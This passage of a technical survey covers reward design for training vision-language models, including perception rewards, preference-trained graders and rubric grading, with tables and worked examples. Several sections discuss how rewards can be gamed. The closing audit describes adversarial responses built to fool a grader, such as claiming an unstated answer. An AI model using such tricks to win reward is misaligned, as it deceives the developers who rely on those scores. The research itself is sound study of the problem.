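reward = F × (0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × format)

F is 1 if a judge prefers the rollout to a reference response for its faithfulness to the image, and 0 otherwise. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a text model, so it relies on structured descriptions of the images written by Gemini.

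The table shows both methods applied to the four chart rollouts, assuming the scorer and the judge make no mistakes. All four rollouts follow the format.

| Rollout | Error | Advantage, answer only | Perceval, misread words | Perceval, other words | PaLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | +1 | – | +1 | +1.72 |
| B | One bar misread | −1 | −1.1 | −1 | −0.65 |
| C | Wrong calculation | −1 | – | −1 | −0.42 |
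| D | Both bars misread | +1 | +0.9 | +1 | −0.65 |

Perceval changes the update only slightly. It still reinforces D's false readings, at 90% of the usual strength, and discourages B's correct subtraction. If every rollout gives the same wrong answer, every advantage A is zero and so is the penalty. PaLMR separates all the rollouts that contain errors from the correct one and penalizes B more than C.

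PaLMR therefore depends much more on its grader. One mistaken judgment removes the whole reward for a correct answer, and even an accurate rollout can earn nothing if the judge ranks the reference response higher. On 100 responses to geometry problems, strong judges' comparisons matched human judgments more than 88% of the time, a higher rate than when a judge scored one response alone. This supports using a text grader with a good description, at least for geometry, but the test is small.

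Both papers include a GRPO baseline trained on the same questions. The table shows some results for their 7-billion-parameter models, in percent.

| Method | Test | GRPO | With added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceval | V\* Bench | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| Perceval | MMStar | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Perceval | MathVista | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Perceval | ChartQA | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| PaLMR | HallusionBench | 66.7 | 70.9 |
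| PaLMR | MMStar | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| PaLMR | MathVerse | 45.9 | 47.5 |
| PaLMR | MathVista | 74.1 | 73.8 |

The clearest gain is PaLMR's 4.2 points on HallusionBench, while neither method raised MathVista scores much. Extra questions can't explain these differences, but both methods also use annotations or descriptions from Gemini, which bring in knowledge that ordinary GRPO doesn't have.

V\* Bench has only 191 questions, so Perceval's gain there is four more correct answers. For a 3-billion-parameter model, raising α from 0 to 0.1 increased the V\* score from 80.1% to 83.2%, but raising it to 0.3 lowered the score to 78.5%. Min and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty also punishes harmless words inside the flagged passages. The highest and lowest scores differ by nine questions, so the best value of α is uncertain.

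Perceval can also correct answers after training. When it flags a claim, the program cuts the answer just before the error, and the policy continues from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the smaller model's V\* score to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for choosing the most common of its answers.

### Measuring how much a step helps the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues avoid separate scorers and checklists. Their reward, stepwise marginal information gain, uses the policy's own predictions. After each step k, a program inserts the reference answer and measures how likely the policy finds it. The score ℓ_k is the logarithm of that likelihood, averaged over the answer's tokens. The gain from the step is

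g_k = max(0, ℓ_k − highest earlier score)

Suppose the reference answer for the chart is a single token, "30", and the policy initially gives it a probability of 0.1.

| After step | Probability of "30" | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the January bar | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 2. Consider an average | 0.15 | 0 |
| 3. Read the March bar and subtract | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The drop after step 2 isn't penalized, but the model also gets no second reward for returning to a score it had already reached. The gains add up to 1.39, the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.10, so the total depends only on the starting score and the best score reached.

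Training uses this total to compare rollouts and gives all the reasoning tokens in a rollout the same advantage, so despite its name, the method doesn't reward good steps more than bad ones within an answer. A version that did assign credit by step averaged 64.4 on four text tests, compared with 64.9 for an otherwise identical version that didn't. This difference could be due to chance.

The measure also can't recognize a false step that leads to the right answer. If rollout D reads the bars as 45 and 75, "30" becomes more likely, and the rollout earns credit. For image questions, the method therefore adds a multiplier based on a comparison with a blank image:

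S = σ(5 × (ℓ_real − ℓ_blank − 0.1))

S is 0.38 if the score is the same with the real image as with a blank one, and 0.88 if the real image raises the score by 0.5. S multiplies the rewards for both information gain and correctness.

However, both scores include the reasoning that the policy wrote while it could see the real image. If the policy wrote "January is 40 and March is 70", the answer is easy to predict even with a blank image. The multiplier can therefore reduce the reward for a careful, complete description. Vision-SR1 instead rewards descriptions that let the model answer without the image.

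The paper applies almost the same reward to text and image questions, so it is a useful test of whether methods carry over from text to images. The table gives averages over four text and four image tests for 3-billion-parameter models. In self-distillation, the model also learns to imitate its own correct answers.

| Training | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Correctness and format | 63.9 | 54.2 |
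| Information gain and format | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| All of these rewards | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| All of these rewards and self-distillation | 65.1 | 59.0 |

Adding information gain to the correctness reward helped slightly on text but hurt slightly on images. The large improvement on images appeared only with self-distillation. The main comparison doesn't include self-distillation with an ordinary correctness reward, so it can't show that the new reward was necessary. Removing the blank-image multiplier from the full method lowered the image average from 59.0 to 56.1, so the multiplier may help despite its flaw. Each result comes from a single run.

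The method adds comparatively little training time, 7% on text, but it requires reference answers and reasoning divided into marked steps.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also used an external process reward model to choose the best of 16 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. This raised the average score from 69.8 to 77.5 on text, but only from 51.9 to 52.6 on images, with a large gain on MMStar and losses of about 8 points on MathVerse and 9 on ChartQA. The benefit of scoring steps didn't fully carry over from text to images, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the scorer misread the images or had poor answers to choose from.

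### Better questions as an alternative

All these additions might be unnecessary if a model can't answer the questions without reading the image. Ye and colleagues' plot questions are like this, so a reward for correct answers alone also rewards perception.

The main comparisons in these papers change the reward and keep the original training questions, while Ye and colleagues change the questions and keep the reward. These comparisons therefore don't test one approach against the other.

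PEARL's ablation is the closest evidence. Its checklist questions are themselves better-chosen tasks, and grading them normally added 1.6 points, more than the 1.2 points from linking them to the reasoning. But training on the checklist questions alone helped slightly less than training on the original questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K, it averaged 42.4 with checklist questions alone, 43.0 with the original questions, and 40.1 without training. Cho and colleagues found that adding checklist questions made their model worse when both rewards trained every part of it.

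A direct test would train two models on the same images with the same amount of computation. One would train on ordinary questions with a perception reward, and the other on questions that require the image, with a reward only for correct answers. The result might depend on the kind of image. Paired questions are hard to make for photographs, so a checklist from a strong model is probably easier there.

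## Reward models trained on human and AI preferences

Some requests about images, such as one for a fairy tale based on a painting, have no reference answer, so developers score the replies with a reward model. Training one requires comparisons between replies, which are plentiful for text but scarce for images. For *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had access to a public collection of about a million labeled text comparisons, but used only 20,000 comparisons with real images or videos. If a reward model could learn to judge replies mostly from text comparisons, developers would need far fewer image comparisons. The reward models in these experiments are VLMs, so they can process the image when scoring a reply, even if they learned their preferences from text alone.

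### The pairwise loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take a VLM and replace its last layer, which predicts words, with a small network that outputs one number. This number, r, is the response's score. For each pair of a chosen and a rejected response, training reduces

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the chosen response is better. Suppose the chosen response reads the shop's bar chart correctly and the rejected one misreads the March bar.

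| Score, chosen | Score, rejected | Difference | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

During training, the reward model changes most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it, and a score of 2 has no fixed meaning. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any such offset.

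Preference labels often come from AI. In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare new responses with existing answers to general questions and questions about documents, and used verifiers for mathematics. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices can learn its preferences and its errors in interpreting images.

### A benchmark for graders

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 prompts with images, each with a better and a worse response. The grader has to pick the better one, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The examples cover general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering (VQA), which here means short questions about a picture.

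For open-ended prompts, two VLMs chosen at random from six wrote the responses, and three annotators compared them. For university-level knowledge and mathematics, a single model wrote ten responses, and the team kept one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. Using the same model for both made it harder to pick the winner by style. Experts, paid $250 an hour, then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers. The team discarded 40% of these examples for flawed reasoning, although a verifier would have given those answers full reward.

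In February 2025, the best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 72%. The top score was 87% on VQA but 65% on code and 61% on recognizing hateful memes.

That result is now out of date. In March 2026, Wang, Huo and colleagues reported 91.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the public version of the benchmark omits the difficult meme questions for licensing reasons, and the newer figure is an average of four groups of categories. Calculated this way, GPT-4o's score rises from 71.5% to 74.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's would rise from 72% to about 78%. Several points of the gain therefore come from the change in calculation, but most of the gain is real.

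Strong results on one benchmark don't guarantee strong results on another. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 examples covering general requests, hallucination (invented visual details) and reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 73.4% across the three categories but only 54.6% on general requests.

### Scores and written judgments

Some graders output only a score, while others explain their reasoning first. R1-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter grader, reads two responses together, writes its reasoning and then picks the better one. Developers can train such a grader with RLVR because its choice can be checked against the recorded preference.

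In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several designs using the same preference data. The last three columns are categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and all scores are percentages.

| Grader | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Code | Safety | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75.6 | 64.5 | 49.3 | 42.9 | 84.3 |
| Verdict without reasoning | 73.1 | 69.3 | 55.5 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
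| R1-Reward before RL | 64.1 | 72.5 | 57.4 | 95.7 | 83.8 |
| R1-Reward | 71.4 | 82.2 | 79.6 | 99.6 | 86.5 |

Written reasoning was associated with much better safety results, and reinforcement learning then produced a large gain on code. VQA scores barely differed. Some of R1-Reward's advantage comes from its additional training stage. When Wang, Huo and colleagues trained both kinds of grader on the same multimodal data, the graders' scores differed by no more than about two points on both benchmarks.

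Written judgments also slow down training. For a group of eight rollouts, a score-only grader makes eight evaluations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had R1-Reward compare all 56 ordered pairs, and waiting for its judgments took up a substantial part of the training time.

### What text comparisons can teach

Text comparisons can teach a reward model to prefer replies that address the request, reason validly and are easy to read. These qualities hardly change when the prompt includes an image. Since the underlying vision-language model can already read images, text comparisons may only need to teach it to express its judgment as a score.

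The grader's ability to check a claim against an image should carry over less well, because no text comparison penalizes a response for contradicting a picture. Text training could even do harm if annotators tended to prefer detailed replies, since the grader could learn to favor a detailed description of a photograph even when some of the details are invented.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues provide a good test of these expectations. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a score-only grader on one preference set at a time. The table shows most of the results, in percent. MM-RLHF is another benchmark with images and videos, and RewardBench contains only text.

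| Training set | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward data (images) | 200,000 | 75.6 | 89.4 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 78.7 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| MMIF (images) | 22,000 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 37.0 | 61.2 |
| Mixed sources (text) | 63,000 | 65.6 | 84.7 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
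| Olmo-2 (text) | 378,000 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 81.6 |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 65,000 | 55.1 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 63,000 | 56.1 | 82.3 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| SHP (text) | 348,000 | 35.9 | 68.2 | 55.9 | 66.4 |

Training on four of these text sets helped the model judge image responses. On Multimodal RewardBench, three of them beat every image set. (The R1-Reward data has two reported scores on this benchmark, 61.7 and 67.9, both below 68.4.) On VL-RewardBench, the useful image sets were clearly better than the text sets, but all four text sets beat the 49.5% that the same VLM scores without preference training.

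SHP didn't help, despite its size, and neither did two of the image sets, MMIF and Omni-Align, so including images isn't enough to make a dataset help. Ultra-Hard keeps only a fifth of a collection of 300,000 pairs, those with the largest difference in quality scores, but it did about as well as the whole collection on most of these tests.

### Results by category

The category scores show where the text-trained graders fall short. Hallucination is from VL-RewardBench and the other columns are from Multimodal RewardBench.

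| Training set | Hallucination | VQA | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward data (images) | 78.4 | 84.1 | 38.2 |
| MMPR (images) | 95.5 | 84.0 | 97.7 |
| RLAIF-V (images) | 92.4 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| Mixed sources (text) | 61.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Olmo-2 (text) | 57.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Tulu-3 (text) | 60.4 | 83.0 | 94.7 |
| Ultra-Hard (text) | 62.6 | 85.8 | 60.2 |

As expected, graders trained on any of the text sets did much worse on hallucination than those trained on the image sets. But they did just as well on VQA, where the right choice also depends on the picture. This is probably because each VQA pair contrasts two short answers. If the VLM can answer the question itself, text training only has to teach it to give correct answers higher scores. A long description may contain many true statements and one false one, and training on text comparisons gives the VLM no practice at finding it.

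The subject of the data also explains some of the gap. RLAIF-V was designed to reduce hallucination, so its high score doesn't come only from having images. But the broader R1-Reward data still scored about 16 points higher than the best text set.

Safety scores vary widely within both groups, so the content of each set seems to matter more than whether it has images. Many of the benchmark's safety examples show a person and ask, for example, whether the person is rich or poor. The right response is "unclear", and a grader could learn that rule from text.

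Transfer from images to text was weaker. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a VLM grader on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets, three with images and four with text. It did no better on text benchmarks than the same VLM trained on the four text datasets alone. It scored 80.9% on RewardBench, while the same VLM scored 84.0% after training on Ultra-Hard alone. Ordinary language models trained on the same text did better than both VLM graders.

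The researchers therefore recommend a separate grader for text prompts, like the one Xiaomi used for MiMo-VL. But the choice of VLM also matters. InternVL3-8B, trained on the same seven datasets, scored 86.0% on RewardBench.

### MSRL's three stages

Wang, Huo and colleagues designed their method to get as much as possible from text before using images. Their graders, based on InternVL3.5, write a judgment and then name the better response.

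In the first stage, the model learns to imitate 40,000 text judgments with written reasons. It then trains with GRPO on 400,000 text preferences, earning one point for choosing the preferred response and one for following the format. The vision encoder and the projector stay frozen.

The second stage uses 20,000 preferences about images and videos, but replaces the images and videos with captions written by GPT-5. The model judges from the captions and receives an extra reward of 0.2 for identifying the type of task. The training mix includes one earlier text example for every five new examples, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from text.

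This stage ends with a form of distillation. The model judges a comparison several times from the image's caption, and a program keeps the most confident judgment that agrees with the majority verdict. The model then sees the image and learns to write both the caption and that judgment. From then on, it always describes an image before judging the responses, so its verdict may be wrong if the description omits or misstates something important.

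The third stage is GRPO on 20,000 preferences with the real images and videos. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter grader's scores on VL-RewardBench without each part. The baseline was trained only on the multimodal preferences.

| Version | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
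| Without stage 1 (text) | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without the caption data | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without stage 3 (real images) | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Removing the text stage lowers the score by 7.1 points, more than removing the real images (3.3), distillation (2.5) or the captions (1.6). Part of the 7.1-point drop may come from the imitation step, which the version without the text stage also lacks.

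The categories partly fit the expected pattern. Removing the text stage lowered the score by 12.7 points on general requests but only 4.8 on hallucination. Without the final stage, the grader was no better than the baseline on hallucination but still far better on general requests. But the 4-billion-parameter grader showed the opposite pattern. The full method raised its hallucination score by 15.1 points over the baseline and its general score by only 5.8, so text can sometimes improve visual accuracy a great deal.

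The version without stage 3 still learned from labels on image responses in stage 2 and saw images during distillation, so its score of 72.6% doesn't establish that text preferences are enough by themselves.

On Multimodal RewardBench, the full method raised the larger grader's score from 76.2% to 80.5%. The safety score rose from 84.3% to 96.4%, but the VQA score rose only from 87.3% to 88.6%. The combined score for general and reasoning questions fell by 1.5 points. Taking a majority vote over 16 judgments raised the final averages to 77.5% on VL-RewardBench and 81.3% on Multimodal RewardBench.

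Wang, Huo and colleagues list R1-Reward slightly behind MSRL, at 80.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. Their figure includes a score of 58.8% for general and reasoning questions, but the category scores that Zhang, Yang and colleagues report for R1-Reward on these questions average 78.6%. Using those scores would raise R1-Reward to about 85%, ahead of MSRL.

### Graders for both text and images

A grader trained on both text and images may lose some of its ability to judge text. This can be roughly checked with two graders from 2025 that have text-only relatives. Zang, Dong and colleagues built IXC-2.5-Reward on the InternLM2 language model and trained it on text, images and video. In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-VL-7B grader on image comparisons first and then added text. About 70% of their 190,000 pairs include images. Scores are percentages, and the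 VL-RewardBench scores are averaged over its three categories.

| Grader | Inputs in training | VL-RewardBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Text | – | 87.6 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Text, images, video | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Text | – | 93.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Text, images | 69.0 | 90.1 |

IXC-2.5-Reward did slightly better on text on average than its relative, which uses a language model from the same family. It scored 14 points higher on difficult chat questions, but 8 points lower on ordinary chat and 4.5 lower on reasoning. Skywork-VL Reward scored three points lower than its relative, but the two have different base models, so the images may not be responsible.

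The Skywork result also shows that preference training can improve some abilities and not others. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on hallucination rose from 42.0% to 80.0%, but its score on reasoning fell from 63.0% to 61.0%, even though the training data included about 50,000 comparisons on reasoning problems.

### Different criteria for different inputs

Giving each response a single score means judging it by one standard, but which of two descriptions of the same image is better can depend on what the reader needs. Someone who wants a photograph described for a catalog might care most about completeness, while someone checking evidence might accept a shorter description if it has no errors.

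Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a benchmark around this problem with 3,725 comparisons from nine tasks, including replies to text, images, video and audio. Annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt to suit its kind of input, then chose the better response under each criterion or called it a tie. This is hard even for people, and the team discarded 23% of the examples for invalid criteria and then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

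The best existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.5% with ties included. Jin and colleagues trained their own grader on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with written criteria, and it scored 65.4% with ties and 73.7% without. They also found that graders that did well on one task of understanding images, video or audio tended to do well on the others, which suggests that some judging skill is general.

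### From benchmark accuracy to useful rewards

A grader that ranks responses correctly can still be a poor reward, and benchmarks can miss this because they ignore how far apart the scores are. Skywork-VL Reward gave 5.86 to one solution of a geometry problem and −15.5 to another with the same correct answer. The Skywork team says the second solution scored lower because it kept repeating the word "wait".

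Suppose a similar grader scores four rollouts for the bar chart. Rollout 1 is accurate, rollouts 2 and 3 misread a bar, and rollout 4 misreads a bar and repeats itself.

| Rollout | Grader's score | Advantage, grader | Verifier's reward | Advantage, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +0.65 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 5 | +0.54 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 5 | +0.54 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −16 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

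The grader ranks the accurate response first, but GRPO reinforces two misreadings almost as strongly. Training on this group would mainly teach the model to avoid repetition.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and usefulness in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same image questions with different rewards. BaseReward is their final grader, trained on the seven combined sets. The combined reward is 1 for a correct answer and otherwise BaseReward's score, which σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. WildVision and LLaVA-Wild test conversation about images.

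| Reward | MMStar | V\* Bench | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 74.9 | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Exact match | 55.7 | 74.8 | 80.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| R1-Reward | 55.7 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 56.3 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| BaseReward and exact match | 56.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

Both learned graders improved conversation but slightly lowered the mathematics score, while exact matching improved mathematics but made conversation worse. Combining the two types of reward improved both. This is the study's most useful practical result, although many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

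However, the combined reward would give a wrong answer with a score of 5 a reward of 0.993, almost as much as a correct one, because the pairwise loss doesn't set a zero point for the scores. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried adding a term that pulls the scores toward zero, but left it out because it reduced benchmark accuracy.

BaseReward scores higher than R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench (80.9 to 71.4) but lower on Multimodal RewardBench (72.8 to 82.2). When the two graders were used in training, BaseReward gave better results on seven of nine measures and trailed by at most 0.3 points on the other two, so VL-RewardBench predicted the outcome better here. But much of R1-Reward's lead on Multimodal RewardBench comes from code and safety, which the tests of the trained models don't cover. A comparison of two graders also can't establish how well either benchmark predicts a grader's usefulness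 in general.

The Skywork team compared three graders by training the same model on preference data chosen by each. Before this training, the model scored 69.2% on MathVista.

| Grader | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, reasoning | MathVista after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.0 | 63.0 | 71.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.0 | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

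The graders rank in the same order by overall benchmark accuracy as by final results. But MathVista tests reasoning, and ranking the graders by accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning category reverses the order. The grader with the lowest overall accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, still produced almost half as much improvement as the best grader.

Zang, Dong and colleagues used IXC-2.5-Reward to train a chat model with PPO. Its WildVision score rose from 37.5 to 74.6, while most scores on multiple-choice and short-answer tests changed by no more than three points. MathVista fell from 63.7 to 63.4 and ChartQA from 82.2 to 80.5.

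The large gain in conversation calls for some caution. The reward model learned partly from GPT-4o's preferences, and models such as GPT-4o also grade the conversation tests, so the chat model may have learned what these judges prefer. Response length may also affect the scores. Zang, Dong and colleagues removed training pairs in which the preferred response was much longer, and the chat model scored even higher without this filter. They attribute this to judges overrating long replies, and kept the filter despite the lower scores.

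## Grading with rubrics

With a rubric, a grader can score faults separately, such as misreading a chart or going on too long. A reward model's single score doesn't show which of these faults a reply has.

### Rubrics for text

Developers used general written criteria before they wrote criteria for individual prompts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) begins with constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model judges answers by a fixed list of principles, such as harmlessness. The same principles apply to every prompt, so they can't specify what a good answer to a particular question contains.

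Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead used a separate list of criteria for each prompt. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can compare the answer with a single correct one. A judge scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. In another version, the judge weighs the criteria itself and gives a single score.

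Suppose a prompt says that a shop's monthly sales were 40 in January and 70 in March, and asks for a two-sentence note to the owner about the change. Many different notes would be good, so grading by exact match with a reference note would not work. A rubric could require the note to give the rise as 30 (weight 3), name no cause for it (weight 2) and be two sentences long (weight 1). A two-sentence note that gives the right figure but attributes the rise to a spring promotion would earn (3 + 1)/6, or about 0.67.

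### What an image adds to a rubric

If the same sales figures appear in a bar chart, the rubric needs criteria for reading the chart. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria into three types: what is visible in the image, what follows from it, and what the instructions require. In its dataset, about 59% of the criteria concern visible facts, 29% inferences and 12% instructions. The table applies these types to the shop example.

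| Type | Sales given in words | Sales shown in a chart | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible fact | – | Gives January's sales as 40 | 2 |
| Visible fact | – | Gives March's sales as 70 | 2 |
| Inference | Gives the rise as 30 | Gives the rise as 30 | 3 |
| Inference | Names no cause for the rise | Names no cause for the rise | 2 |
| Instruction | Has two sentences | Has two sentences | 1 |

Copying two numbers from the prompt is so easy that criteria for it would rarely distinguish between responses. Reading them from a chart is harder, so the extra criteria are useful there. The chart shows that sales rose but gives no evidence of why, so the criterion about causes checks whether the model infers more than the image supports.

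The next table shows the scores for notes based on the four earlier chart rollouts. As before, B misreads March, C adds instead of subtracting, and D misreads both bars but still gets 30. All four meet the last two criteria.

| Rollout | Answer-only reward | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +1.60 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.07 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.7 | 0 |
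| D | 1 | +1 | 0.6 | −0.53 |

The rubric detects D's misreadings, but it also ranks C above D even though C's answer is far from correct. Multimodal methods therefore usually either add a separate reward for the final answer or give no reward unless that answer is correct.

### Choosing a grader for each criterion

In RLR³, a method from Yu and colleagues, several frontier models draft a rubric from the image, the question and any reference answer. A final step merges the drafts and removes criteria missing from most of them. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. If a program can check the criterion, a tag names the verifier to use. The rubrics average about three criteria, and about 61% of the criteria can be checked this way.

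For a checkable criterion, a language model called the extractor copies the relevant value from the response, and a verifier compares it with the reference. The verifiers cover familiar types of value, such as mathematical expressions, copied text and boxes. For any other criterion, a judge compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. The same language model serves as extractor and judge.

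Yu and colleagues restrict what this model receives. The extractor gets the question, the response and the criterion, but never the reference, because it might copy the correct value from there when the response doesn't contain it. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, since a grader that can work out the answer might credit the response with it. (The scoring prompt printed in the paper does mention an image, which contradicts this description.)

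These restrictions affect the wording of the criteria. Tian and colleagues' judge receives only the response and one criterion, so the criterion has to include the fact, as in "Gives January's sales as 40". Yu and colleagues would word the criterion as "Gives January's sales" and put the 40 in a separate field.

They also forbid criteria that only look checkable by a program. For example, a rubric writer could turn "correctly says that the man in the red hat is left of the bicycle" into a true-or-false value and send it to a verifier. The language model would then make the whole judgment, and the program would only check that the value is "true".

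A grader needs training to follow such a procedure reliably. Before training, Yu and colleagues' grader matched the combined labels of several frontier models on 71.7% of criteria. Training it to imitate those models raised agreement to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. The trained grader still made at least one mistake on about one response in eight.

### Rescaling and essential criteria

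Some verifiers give scores that are close together. Three transcriptions of a sign might score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 for text similarity, and in a weighted sum these differences would have little effect compared with a criterion scored 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues therefore stretch the scores within each group of rollouts.

The new range depends on a threshold. The lower end is 0 if the worst score is below the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end is 1 if the best score is above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the three transcriptions get a range of 0.5 to 1, and

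new score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (score − 0.90) / (0.98 − 0.90)

which gives 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The rescaling matters only when a rubric combines several criteria. If similarity were the only criterion, GRPO's advantages would be the same with or without it. At this threshold, the rescaling also leaves the judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged, so it affects only the verifiers that give partial credit.

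The rescaled scores then pass through a gate, which sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Repetition loops and mixed languages also set the reward to zero. In the shop example, the result depends on which criteria are essential.

| Rollout | Reward, rise essential | Advantage | Reward, rise and both bars essential | Advantage |
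|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 0 | −0.94 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −0.94 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.6 | +0.47 | 0 | −0.58 |

If only the rise is essential, failing that one criterion reduces C's reward from 0.7 to zero. But the reward again reinforces D's lucky answer, and it no longer distinguishes B's misreading from C's bad arithmetic. Yu and colleagues' instructions treat intermediate image facts as additional criteria, so a typical rubric would make only the rise essential.

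The gate and the rescaling can also interact badly. Suppose a sign has two lines, each with its own essential criterion, and the three transcriptions score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 on both criteria. After rescaling, the first two transcriptions each have two partly met criteria and receive no reward, while the third receives full reward. Conversely, if three rollouts score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 on a single essential criterion, rescaling raises the best score to 0.5, so that rollout passes the gate even though all three failed.

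### Results against RLVR

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with RLVR and with RLR³ on three open collections of image questions. The model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before this training.

| Training data | RLVR | RLR³ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

RLR³ scored higher than RLVR in 31 of the 45 individual comparisons and lower in 12. The differences ranged from +7.0 points on We-Math, after training on OpenMMR, to −3.6 on DynaMath, after training on DeepVision. On a counting test, the model trained on ViRL scored 93.2 with RLR³ and 87.3 with RLVR, which suggests the rubrics helped with more than mathematics. The paper describes the gain from training on OpenMMR as smaller than the others and attributes this to the many visual puzzles in that data, but its table shows the largest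 gain there.

These averages are probably a little too high for both methods. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 1,000 steps, then reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints favors lucky results, which can matter when the differences are only about one point. However, RLR³ scored higher on all three training sets, and the choice of checkpoint may have helped RLVR more, because RLVR's scores more often leveled off or fell late in training.

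### An audit of undeserved credit

Yu and colleagues also measured how often their grader gives undeserved credit. They tested it on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, which were split evenly among four kinds. To create the adversarial responses, they first searched for tricks that fooled the grader, such as writing an elaborate derivation and claiming to have reached the answer without ever stating it. The table shows accuracy on ordinary responses and the false-positive rate on each kind of bad response, in percent.

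| Setup | Ordinary, accuracy | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ grader | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader with the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Unlimited exposure, with the reference | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No verifier | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

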